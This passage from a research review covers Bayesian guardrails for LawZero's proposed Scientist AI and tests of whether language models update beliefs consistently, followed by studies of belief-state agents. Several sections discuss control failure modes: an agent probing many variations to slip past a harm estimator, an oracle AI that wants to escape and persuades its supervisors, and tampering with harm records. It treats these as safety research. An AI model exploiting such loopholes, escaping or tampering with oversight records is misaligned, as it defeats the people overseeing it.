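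The argument also has a narrow scope. It leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and data that someone has selected to cause harm. It measures danger by the ideal posterior, so it does not count hazards for which the data contain no evidence. It gives good reason to expect less implicit agency than in systems trained on people's approval, because the training method removes a signal that encourages such agency, but it does not show how much would remain.

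### Blocking an action that might cause harm

The Predictor can also check outputs before anyone acts on them. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the probability at 55 per cent. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, then queries the Predictor for the probability that releasing this answer would lead to harm. If that probability is 30 per cent, the scaffold withholds the answer.

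The rule in the 2026 paper blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. An answer that raised the risk from 1 to 30 per cent would increase the log-odds by 3.75, while one that raised it from 29 to 30 per cent would increase them by only 0.05.

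This kind of comparison suits cases in which doing nothing is safe. A medical system can cause harm by withholding a warning, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a different analysis. Small increases can also accumulate over a long task. Suppose α is 0.10 and each of fifty answers adds 0.09. Every answer passes, but if the increases add up, a risk of one in 1,000 grows to about 8 per cent. The safety argument therefore also depends on the assumption that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly.

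### When the average hides a plausible danger

The posterior predictive can hide disagreement between theories. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a vote by a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory. If that expert is in the minority, the committee may approve a harmful action. The safest response is to act on the highest estimate of harm from any expert whose theory is still plausible.

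Suppose an agent proposes an action and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The average probability of harm is 0.057. A guardrail that blocks actions with a probability of harm above 0.10 would allow the action if it used the average and block it if it used theory C.

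To decide which theories are plausible, the 2024 method ranks them from most to least probable. A theory belongs to the plausible set S if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. (This α is a different quantity from the threshold in the 2026 rule.) The bound is then

P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ max over τ in S of P(harm | x, τ, D)

where τ* is the true theory. In words, the real risk is no higher than the worst estimate from any plausible theory. This holds at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The observations do not have to be independent, but the true theory has to be among the hypotheses.

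Suppose each theory in the example had a prior of one third and α is 0.04. Theory C is in the plausible set because 0.05 is more than 0.04 × 1, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 85 per cent if δ is 0.15. For 99 per cent, α would have to be below 0.0033. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million, which could easily happen in a realistic set of hypotheses, 99 per cent would require an α below 0.00000001. The guardrail would then have to take into account extremely improbable theories, some of which would predict harm from almost anything.

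A simulated game shows the same trade-off. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. The rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which give 1,024 possible theories. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, with sometimes more and sometimes fewer explosions. A 95 per cent guarantee in this game needs an α below 0.00005, toward the low end where the guardrail rejected almost every action.

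The game also shows that risk can build up over a whole task even when the risk of each action is limited. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the threshold was 0.1. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times has a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

### Rare errors and agents that look for them

All of this assumes something close to the true posterior, which a network only approximates. The approximation might be accurate on nearly all questions but fail on the few that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that the approximation improves with computing power, that training must give safety questions adequate weight, and that the scaffold should leave a margin for error and withhold answers when uncertainty is large. They prove that if the network converges on the posterior as training continues, confident mistakes become rare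 among the questions people ask.

An agent working against the guardrail does not ask typical questions, though. Suppose the Predictor badly underestimates the harm of one dangerous plan in 10,000. An agent that can try 10,000 independent variations has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past the guardrail. The 2024 paper lists the problem of an agent learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate among its open questions. The 2026 reply is that approximation errors do not by themselves give the Predictor a motive to steer the world. That does not protect against an agent with goals of its own.

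### Forecasts that change what they predict

A predictor without goals can still influence events once people read its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) raised this problem for an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions. The paper treats the oracle as an agent that wants to escape and might persuade its supervisors to release it. Bengio proposes training a system that never develops a wish to escape, instead of confining one that has it.

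A remaining problem is that some forecasts make themselves true. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.02 if the published risk is below 0.10, but with probability 0.80 if the published risk is higher, because depositors will panic. Forecasts of 0.02 and 0.80 would each be correct once published, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

The 2026 design treats publication as an action whose effects the Predictor can forecast. The scaffold queries the Predictor about what would happen if each number were released, looks for numbers that would remain correct, and chooses among them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with less expected harm. Alternatively, the 2025 paper suggests predicting what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no effect. This avoids self-fulfilling forecasts, but the prediction may be wrong in a world where people read it.

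With the written rule, the system does steer events towards the safer forecast, but the choice is made in code that people can inspect and change. Whether it continues to be made there depends partly on the developer. If a company keeps one version of the Predictor because customers liked its answers, it reintroduces the signal that the training rules exclude.

The 2017 paper also proposes limiting an oracle to a short list of answers that are probably safe. A single probability released by the Predictor leaves little room for persuasion, but the Explainer's written statements leave more.

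### What is true and what people would believe

Training data come from people and instruments, and both can be wrong. A network asked what is true might therefore learn to output what a well-informed person would believe instead of what it has inferred. The two answers agree whenever people are right, so ordinary tests will not distinguish them, but an independent answer would be most valuable when people are mistaken. Getting a network to output what it has inferred is called eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Bengio and colleagues credit to a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu.

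To keep statements from taking on hidden meanings, Bengio and colleagues rely partly on separating claims from facts. A user can ask about X itself, and the Predictor has had to use "X is true" to explain many records. They expect it to learn the intended meaning because one fact can explain reports from many sources, while a hidden meaning that fit them all would usually require a longer explanation. They also expect the Explainer's statements to expose reasoning that does not support its conclusion.

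This helps most when the sources disagree or make different mistakes, and less when they would all make the same one. The 2024 paper gives a precise version of this difficulty by comparing two theories, one that the harm data show when harm occurred and one that they show when someone recorded it. As long as the recording works, both theories give every observation the same probability, so even a million observations leave their relative odds unchanged from the prior.

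The cautious guardrail has an advantage over the average here. With a small enough α, it will very probably keep both theories in its plausible set until the recording first fails. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block it before it happens. This works only if the Predictor represents both theories. A network may contain knowledge that the Explainer never puts into words, and Bengio and colleagues describe this wider problem as only partly solved.

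### How much the probabilities add

A sceptic could accept the aims of Scientist AI but argue that the hard part is finding hypotheses that people can read and that predict well, and that once a researcher has a few, weighting them carefully in a Bayesian way adds little. Domke's opinion-poll example gives this view some support, because one program received essentially all the weight.

The bandit game provides evidence against the sceptic's view. Setting α to 1 leaves only the most probable theory in the plausible set, and explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. Considering less probable theories prevented harm, and the guardrail needed their posteriors to decide which ones to consider. But the researchers supplied all 1,024 theories in advance, so the game does not test how hard it is to find good ones. The sceptic may well be right about ordinary scientific work. The case for probabilities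 is stronger in a guardrail, where a theory with a 5 per cent chance of being true can be reason enough to stop.

### What researchers have built

The bandit game tests a guardrail in a small artificial world and involves no trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper reports no experiments. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components of Scientist AI at scale, which suggests that much of this work had yet to be done.

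Some of the assumptions can be tested without a full system. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on labelled data with their objective and measuring whether it becomes safer and more accurate. They also propose asking the network for the probability of the same claim in two forms, once as a fact and once as something a source said. If the two probabilities were close even for sources known to be unreliable, the network would not have learned the distinction the design depends on.

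## Do language models update consistently from evidence in their context?

The case for a Bayesian controller relies partly on the claim that language models do not update as Bayes' rule requires. Filbry and colleagues think this claim is out of date for models that reason before they answer. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from tests of the martingale property, a consequence of Bayes' rule.

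### A forecast that cannot expect to drift

The martingale property means that a coherent predictor cannot expect its own forecast to drift. In the flight example, the assistant starts by giving a cheap choice a probability of 0.55. If the user picks the cheap flight, the forecast for the next round rises to 0.664. If the user picks the fast one, it falls to 0.411. Weighted by how probable the assistant thinks each choice is, the two forecasts average out to the present one:

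0.55 × 0.664 + 0.45 × 0.411 = 0.55

An assistant that moved its forecast to 0.75 after a cheap choice and to 0.45 after a fast one would break the rule. Weighted by the probability of each choice, those forecasts average 0.615, which is higher than the assistant's current forecast. An assistant that expects new evidence to raise its forecast should have raised it already.

The user's actual choices can still push the forecast steadily in one direction. If the user is in fact price-minded, the forecast will tend to climb towards 0.8. The property concerns only what the assistant should expect given its own beliefs.

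A system can pass the test without following Bayes' rule. Suppose an assistant moves its belief only half as far as it should after every choice. It still passes, because half of a change that averages zero also averages zero. But its probability for "price-minded" is 0.463 after a cheap choice and then a fast one, and 0.481 after the same choices in reverse order. A full check therefore also has to present the same evidence in different orders.

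### The first tests

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a drug trial to explain the danger of inconsistent updating. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the other 50, to help decide whether to stop the trial early. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model's forecast for patient 100, averaged over many simulations of patients 51 to 99, should equal its forecast for patient 51. If the two forecasts differ, the model has treated its own output as new evidence.

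Falck and colleagues ran three experiments in which language models continued a list of observations many times. The lists contained zeros and ones, numbers drawn from a bell curve, or sentences about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tests, GPT-4. The researchers checked whether the average value stayed the same along the continuation, and whether each value was related as strongly to later values as to the next one. They had a Bayesian model continue the same lists to show how much variation to expect by chance.

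Given 50 zeros and ones, most models passed when tested on the next 25 values, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when the test covered 100 values. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on the bell-curve data, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the sentences.

The researchers also measured uncertainty. A Bayesian's uncertainty about an unknown rate shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data should halve it. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian pattern. Someone relying on one of the worse models could not tell how much another 50 patients would reduce the uncertainty.

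Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The failures over long continuations are their weakest evidence, because small errors accumulate in any approximate system. A model with a 1 per cent chance of an error at each value has a 63 per cent chance of at least one error in 100 values. They kept most continuations short for this reason, and some models failed even on those. None of the models is current or was trained to reason at length. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse on the zeros and ones than the larger GPT-3, possibly because OpenAI had tuned them to follow instructions. If so, some of the inconsistency comes from that later training rather than from text prediction itself.

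### How much the inconsistency costs

A failed test shows that a model is inconsistent but not whether the inconsistency matters. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the inconsistency worsens predictions, in bits of log loss. Suppose the correct forecast is 0.65, and a model gives 0.60 when it reads the evidence in one order and 0.70 in another. The average of the two forecasts is correct, but using either order alone adds about 0.008 bits of expected log loss per prediction.

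Two Qwen 2.5 models predicted sequences of zeros and ones. After 256 observations, the 7-billion-parameter model's log loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than that of the Bayesian forecasts, and the 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.011 bits higher. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps every forecast above zero. Although the models violate the martingale property, they predict almost as well as a system that satisfies it.

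The order effect comes largely from positional encoding, which marks each word's position in the text. Chlon and colleagues trained small networks with four kinds of positional encoding and with none. Only the networks with none gave the same forecast whatever order the evidence came in. Language models need positional encoding to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but it also makes them treat unordered evidence as a sequence.

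One remedy is to show the model the evidence in several orders and average its forecasts. On 1,200 exam questions, this improved the probabilities slightly but hardly changed the answers. The averaged forecast was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of those the model was wrong in every order.

A small loss in bits is reassuring for a system that only predicts the next observation, but less so for one that acts on its beliefs about hypotheses. In the flight example, a forecast of 0.78 for another cheap choice corresponds to a belief of 0.96 that the user is price-minded, and a forecast of 0.79 corresponds to 0.98. Using one forecast when the other is correct adds only about 0.0004 bits of expected loss, but the probability that the user is not price-minded is twice as high under the first belief (0.04) as under the second (0.02).

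### Which prior a network learns

A network can also combine evidence correctly but start from an unexpected prior. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to find the rule relating inputs to outputs from up to 16 examples. They varied how many different rules appeared in training.

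With up to about 64 rules, the network behaved like a Bayesian whose prior contained only those rules. It did very well on those rules but badly on new ones. With more rules, it moved away from that prior and got better at new rules. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, more training data brought the network closer to ridge regression, which is the Bayesian answer under a prior that covers every possible rule.

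Suppose every line in training had a slope of 1 or 3, and a new line has a slope of 2.4. As the points from it accumulate, a Bayesian whose prior includes only the training slopes will become certain that the slope is 3, while ridge regression will settle on 2.4.

"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title therefore means only that the network departs from the prior its training tasks would give it. Because of this, it does better on new tasks and slightly worse on the tasks it trained on. The result weakens Xie and colleagues' account, which assumes that a language model has learned its training distribution perfectly, but it is not evidence that networks combine evidence badly. Since the experiment used tiny networks and one kind of problem, it doesn't show how a language model would handle something like flight preferences.

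### When the evidence arrives in a conversation

BayesBench, the benchmark by Samanta and colleagues, is closer to long-horizon inference because evidence can arrive one message at a time. The single-turn version gives the model all the evidence so far in a new prompt. The multi-turn version adds each piece to a running conversation that also contains the model's replies.

Grouping the same evidence into messages differently can change a model's answer, although Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any grouping. On the coin task, the smallest Qwen model was off by an average of 26.4 percentage points when each toss came in its own message, 15.3 points with ten tosses per message, and 18.2 points with all hundred in one message. The gap between formats was smaller for larger models.

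In the film task, a model infers a user's type from 50 ratings and predicts another rating. The table shows how far the models' probabilities were from the Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 100 (no overlap).

| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
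| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models were closer to the Bayesian reference on the user's type but generally further from it on the rating. Overconfidence could explain this. If the correct probabilities are 0.3 for three stars, 0.4 for four and 0.3 for five, a model that is certain of four stars has the right average but a distance of 60. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because the reference used each type's full distribution of ratings and the models saw only averages. But this was true of every model, so it doesn't explain why the larger ones did worse on the rating.

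Taking part in a conversation also affected the models' judgments. In a medical task, a simulated patient reported symptoms accurately, either in conversation or as a plain series of facts. Five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower in conversation than when given the plain facts. The two largest models showed no clear difference. In another task, based on disputes posted on Reddit, models were less likely to blame the poster when talking to a simulation of that person. One possible reason is that the model's own sympathetic replies become part of its context and count as evidence.

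*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern within a model's written reasoning. The paper compared the model's belief at the start of the reasoning with its belief at the end, on forecasting questions, disputed opinions and reviews of academic papers. The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief, and it should be zero. With a slope of 0.2, the average change is 0.12 higher for beliefs that start at 0.8 than for beliefs that start at 0.2.

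Across models that included GPT-4o and Llama 4, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, and a stronger tendency was associated with less accurate forecasts. These beliefs were estimated from the text by another language model, however. If a model's opening sentences are more cautious than they need to be and its later ones are firmer, the same pattern will appear, so the score can't fully distinguish reinforcement of existing beliefs from overly cautious opening wording.

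### Reasoning models in 2026

BayesBench did not include reasoning models, so it cannot show whether they close the gap. In tests by Filbry and colleagues, reasoning and the ability to run code greatly improved updating. Their ProteinWorld task supplied the probabilities needed for an exact posterior. Their 20 Questions task did not, so they checked whether a model's updates agreed with its own probabilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked whether models are also consistent when they have to infer a hidden fact from written records. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had found that earlier models' probability judgments were often inconsistent and broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people's.

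Potash's test uses the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

The martingale property is this law with z replaced by the next observation. In one of Potash's items, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and each has a record of past accuracy. The probability that the *Vigoum Gazette* is careful is 0.258. The probability of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be 0.307. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

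The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the totals implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on the simpler items that stated every probability. The gaps were largest on claims with several linked parts, described in words such as "usually". On these, Haiku's average gap was equivalent to nearly 20 percentage points around the middle of the scale.

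Being able to reason before answering seems to matter a great deal, but reasoning for longer did not make models more consistent. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. A model was also no more consistent on the wordings of a question that it reasoned about for longer.

The comparison uses 90 items, each with a fixed set of records. Its results and those of Filbry and colleagues make it hard to argue that the best current language models cannot update coherently. Neither test covers hundreds of steps, where small inconsistencies would have time to build up.

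### Four ways to get the wrong probability

After the choices cheap, cheap, fast, the correct probability that the flight user is price-minded is 0.670. An assistant can miss it for four different reasons:

| Failure | What the assistant does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | Starts at 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 0.337 |
| Wrong likelihood | Thinks speed-minded users choose cheap flights 60% of the time, not 30% | 0.471 |
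| Wrong combination | Ignores the fast choice | 0.877 |
| Wrong report | Reaches 0.670 internally but states 0.9 | 0.9 |

The martingale test cannot detect the first two failures, a bad prior and bad likelihoods, because an assistant with either can still be perfectly coherent. Violations of the martingale property point to the other two failures.

An external module combines numbers correctly by construction, but its answer may be no more accurate than the model's direct answer. In Potash's test, the total computed from a model's separate answers is what a module would produce if it took all its numbers from that model. This total was closer to the truth than the model's direct answer in only 39 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

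Comparing a model's direct answer with its own total can still help identify larger errors. When the two were far apart, the model's error was two to five times as large as when they agreed. A module could use such disagreements to decide when to involve a person, even if it could not tell which answer was right.

A module can also help with a wrong prior, because it stores the prior as a number that someone can replace. An airline with booking records could change 0.5 to 0.2. If the prior comes from the language model and nobody has better information, the module will use the wrong prior in its calculations.

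Wrong likelihoods are the hardest errors to fix this way. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which a language model estimates how strongly each piece of evidence favours a hypothesis and Bayes' rule combines the estimates. The summary the model reads omits the current probability, so that the existing belief does not influence the next estimate. This guards against the kind of entrenchment that He and colleagues describe.

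Multiplying likelihood ratios double-counts evidence that overlaps, such as a news article that merely repeats another. If each article favours a hypothesis by 3 to 1, multiplying the two ratios raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, when it should stop at 0.75. Giving each article a reliability weight of 0.5, like the weights in Papamarkou and colleagues' controller, would correct this. The same weights would undercount the evidence from two independent articles, so the system still has to detect which articles are copies.

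A network's answer can be less accurate than the information it holds internally. Chlon and colleagues could read the running count of zeros and ones from a network's internal activity almost perfectly. When they copied that part of the activity from one prompt into another, the forecast moved most of the way to the one expected for the copied count, so the network was using the count. A probabilistic reasoning module avoids misreported posteriors by computing the posterior itself instead of asking the network for it. However, the module cannot recover information in the network that the network doesn't put into words, and the likelihoods it receives are also the network's reports, so they can be wrong too.

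### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether a module is still needed for updating, researchers could simulate cases with known probabilities, such as customers or faulty machines, and have a program describe each event in prose. A current reasoning model would read 200 events one at a time, in several orders, and give its probability for each hypothesis after each event. In separate conversations, it would estimate the prior and the likelihood of each event under each hypothesis, and code would combine these estimates.

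This gives three probabilities to compare at every step. Suppose that after 200 events the exact posterior is 0.67, the posterior computed from the model's own estimates is 0.60, and the model states 0.85. The gap between 0.67 and 0.60 comes from errors in the model's estimates of the prior and the likelihoods. The gap between 0.60 and 0.85 comes from how the model combines those estimates or how it reports the result. Researchers could separate these two explanations by probing the network or by checking whether the model's choices fit 0.60 or 0.85. Giving the exact calculation the same evidence as the model, as Filbry and colleagues do, would keep poor choices of experiment from affecting the comparison.

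If the language model's stated belief stayed as close to the exact posterior as the module's computed belief, regardless of the order of events and through the last one, the module would not improve the updating itself. If the stated belief drifted further from the posterior as events accumulated and the computed belief did not, the module would be useful, even if the language model supplied all its numbers. If both beliefs were equally far off, researchers would do better to work on how the model reads evidence.

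## Do explicit beliefs help agents on long tasks?

A language model can update its beliefs consistently in a short test and still fail a long task. An agent that repairs software or searches a house sees only part of its surroundings at each step. It has to remember what it found thirty steps ago, notice which of those findings no longer hold, and decide where to look next. Some researchers think the agent needs an explicit belief state to do this, while others expect a strong model to do as well with a plain record of what has happened.

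### What to carry from one step to the next

Suppose a household robot is looking for a mug, which is equally likely to be in the cabinet, the sink or the fridge. It opens the fridge and finds no mug. It could carry that result forward in any of these formats:

| Format | What the robot keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every action and observation so far | Nothing at first, but the record grows at every step and mixes current facts with outdated ones |
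| Written summary | "The mug is probably in the cabinet" | The sink, and any detail the writer left out |
| Claims with certainty labels | "Possibly in the cabinet", "possibly in the sink" | The exact odds, and the fact that only one claim can be true |
| Hypotheses as vectors | Two lists of numbers, each with a weight | Wording that a person can read, and whatever does not fit in a fixed number of vectors |
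| Numerical posterior | Cabinet 0.5, sink 0.5 | Anything outside the designer's list of hypotheses |

A written summary can lose much of what an agent has observed. *LAMB* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) tested PABU, an agent that keeps short written notes on its progress. A language model read the notes and tried to identify which of four candidates the agent had seen eight actions earlier. It was right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 100 per cent when it read the full history.

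Labelled claims record the alternatives but not how they depend on each other. If the robot gives "in the cabinet" and "in the sink" a probability of 0.5 each and treats them as independent, it gives a probability of 0.25 that the mug is in both places and 0.25 that it is in neither.

Exact numbers matter most when a modest difference in probability changes the decision. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and produces a growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. After one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is there is 0.85, and opening the right-hand door has an expected value of −6.5. After a second growl from the left, the probability is 0.970 and the expected value is +6.7. An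 agent that records only "probably on the left" in both cases cannot tell when to stop listening.

Chattopadhayay and Halder's module computes this posterior and gives the language model only the probabilities, not the history. The module needs a full list of possible states and the probability of every state change and observation, which a designer can supply for a puzzle but rarely for a real task. They report that an agent using the module outperformed one that saw only the latest observation and one that kept its belief in prose. But they ran only 40 games per setting and lacked the resources for their planned comparison with an agent that reads a growing history.

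### Claims with degrees of certainty

Most agents work in settings where nobody can list all the possible states. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the belief in words. One copy of a small language model writes the belief and another chooses the actions. At each step, the belief model reads the goal, its previous list of claims and the new observation, then writes a new list. Each claim has one of seven labels, including "confirmed", "probable", "possible" and "unknown". The acting model receives the goal, the list and the latest observation but not the history, so its input stays about the same length throughout the game.

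Singh and colleagues trained both copies by reinforcement learning. The acting model earned a reward for finishing the game. The belief model earned rewards for adding new facts, dropping outdated ones, matching the true state of the game (as judged by another language model) and contributing to a win. It also earned a reward for spreading its labels evenly over the scale. Bayes' rule does not imply an even spread, because an agent that has explored the whole house should be certain of nearly everything.

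Training used only Quest, a text adventure with keys, doors and containers. The tests used 200 new games each of a treasure hunt, a cooking game and Quest, with up to 100 actions per game. The table gives the average percentage of games won.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.7 | 65.3 |
| Trained to act from the full history | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
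| Agent-BRACE with two labels instead of seven | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Agent-BRACE with only the acting model trained | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Agent-BRACE with a plain summary instead of claims | 39.4 | 45.3 |

For the smaller model, most of the improvement comes from training, which raised its score by 54 points without explicit beliefs. Agent-BRACE added another 14.5 points. The version with two labels is the most useful comparison because it also keeps the context short and trains the belief model. It scored lower than full Agent-BRACE, by 4.5 points with the smaller model and 14 with the larger one, so degrees of certainty seem to provide a benefit beyond that of short context and training.

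Singh and colleagues did not train the summariser, so the fall to 39.4 and 45.3 with plain summaries is weaker evidence than it looks. A fairer comparison is with the version in which they trained only the acting model, which scored 11 to 12 points higher than the plain summaries. Part of that gap may still come from an initial round of fine-tuning that taught the belief model its format.

The benefit also depends on the game. In the cooking game, Agent-BRACE with the 4-billion-parameter model won 69.0 per cent of games, compared with 75.5 for the model trained on the full history and 69.5 for the untrained model. When Singh and colleagues removed the rewards for correct and up-to-date claims, its cooking score rose to 82.0, but its scores on the other two games fell. Beliefs that a judge considers more accurate are not always more useful to the agent. On ALFWorld, a simulated household,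 Agent-BRACE completed 30.7 per cent of tasks, and the model trained on the full history completed 27.9.

The labels are not posterior probabilities, and they do poorly when treated as probabilities. Singh and colleagues converted them to numbers, from 1 for "confirmed" to 0 for "unknown", and computed the Brier score, the average squared gap between the number and the truth, where lower is better. It fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over 14 steps. They describe this as better than chance, but even the final score is worse than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would earn. Part of the error comes from the conversion, which treats "unknown" claims as certainly false. The agent used that label when it had no evidence, and between 54 and 68 per cent of these claims were true. Claims labelled "confirmed" were true at least 95 per cent of the time.

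### Belief trapping

An agent can write down a sensible belief and still make no progress towards its goal. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define belief trapping as continuing to act without meaningful progress towards the goal. One cause is a false belief. For example, a robot that is sure the mug is in the cabinet may keep reopening the cabinet. An agent with accurate beliefs is also trapped if it keeps ordering medical tests that cannot distinguish between the remaining diagnoses.

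PoS (Progression of States) is a system that works with an unmodified language model. The agent's belief lists the relevant objects, their states and the relations between them, with a confidence and any supporting evidence. It also lists what the agent still has to find out and do. After each action, the language model drafts a new belief. In a separate call, the same model checks the draft for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims that conflict with the observations. The agent revises the draft before acting on it.

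To detect trapping, PoS looks at the last few steps and computes a health score:

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of open requirements that stayed open throughout, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the belief returned to an earlier state. PoS computes P separately for things to find out and things to do, and uses the larger value. Suppose the robot's only requirement is to find the mug. If it has made no progress in four of the last five steps and R is 0.5, its health is 1 − 1 × 0.8, or 0.2. If it had made progress at every step without repeating itself, its health would be 1 even though it had not found the mug.

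When health falls below a threshold, PoS adds instructions for the next action. If the belief has stopped changing, the agent must not repeat the action that had no effect. If the agent is stuck in a loop, it must break the loop. If it keeps learning things irrelevant to the open requirement, it must return to that requirement. In each case, it must also either look for evidence that distinguishes between the remaining possibilities or make a change the task needs.

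Luo and colleagues tested PoS on household tasks (ALFWorld), office and data work (LOCA-Bench), faults in software systems (RCA-100) and medical diagnosis (ClinDiag). Each cell gives the success rate (%) with the full history and then with PoS.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7 → 88.8 | 81.3 → 94.0 | 93.3 → 97.0 |
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6 → 56.4 | 69.7 → 74.3 | 62.9 → 70.9 |
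| RCA-100 | 24.3 → 38.8 | 36.9 → 51.5 | 32.0 → 49.5 |
| ClinDiag | 38.9 → 45.0 | 49.2 → 54.8 | 46.9 → 52.2 |

Training cannot explain these gains, because PoS involves none. Shorter context probably does not explain most of them either, since three rival methods that compress, select or reorganise the record did not reliably beat using the full history. One of them, PACE, scored 25 to 28 points below the full history on LOCA-Bench.

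The consistency checks and the recovery step matter more than writing the belief down. With Qwen3.7-Plus on ALFWorld, removing the checks lowered success from 88.8 to 73.9 per cent, and removing trap detection and recovery lowered it to 73.1. With GLM-5.3, PoS without recovery did slightly worse than using the full history. In medical diagnosis, however, removing the checks lowered performance by less than one point.

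On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, the method used about 1.8 million tokens per case on average, 5.06 times as many as the full-history agent. The acting agent used 21 per cent fewer tokens than the full-history agent, but maintaining the belief took about 697,000 and the checks about 822,000. Luo and colleagues did not let the full-history agent use as many tokens, for instance to check its own conclusions or to try each case five times and take the most common answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computation rather than from the belief.

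The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the confidence scores, since every version of PoS includes them. These scores are not a posterior, because PoS scores each claim separately and does not make the scores of competing explanations add up to 1. It could give 0.8 to each of two causes when only one can be right.

### Several hypotheses in vectors

Ding and colleagues' system, LAMB, stores the belief as vectors inside the network instead of in words. One vector holds what all the hypotheses share, such as that the fridge is empty. Eight others represent competing hypotheses, each with a weight. At every step, the system:

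1. scores how well each hypothesis predicted the result of the last action;
2. updates the shared vector from the new observation, and each hypothesis from the observation and its score;
3. uses a small network to compute new weights from the updated vectors.

The language model, Qwen3-8B, receives the belief as twelve extra tokens before the current observation. Because each hypothesis can represent a whole situation, LAMB can assign zero probability to the mug being in two places at once, which is not possible when probabilities are assigned to claims separately.

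The weights add up to 1, but the system updates them with a trained network rather than Bayes' rule. The probability of the last result under each hypothesis is only one of the network's inputs. The system also learned from expert actions and from simulator facts that most real tasks don't provide, such as where each object really was.

The main results are all percentages. For ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, they show tasks completed. For BabyAI, a grid world, and Crafter, a survival game, they show partial progress.

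| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, full history, untrained | 24.0 | 1.5 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, full history, untrained | 39.5 | 16.5 | 64.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, full history, untrained | 97.5 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 50.9 |
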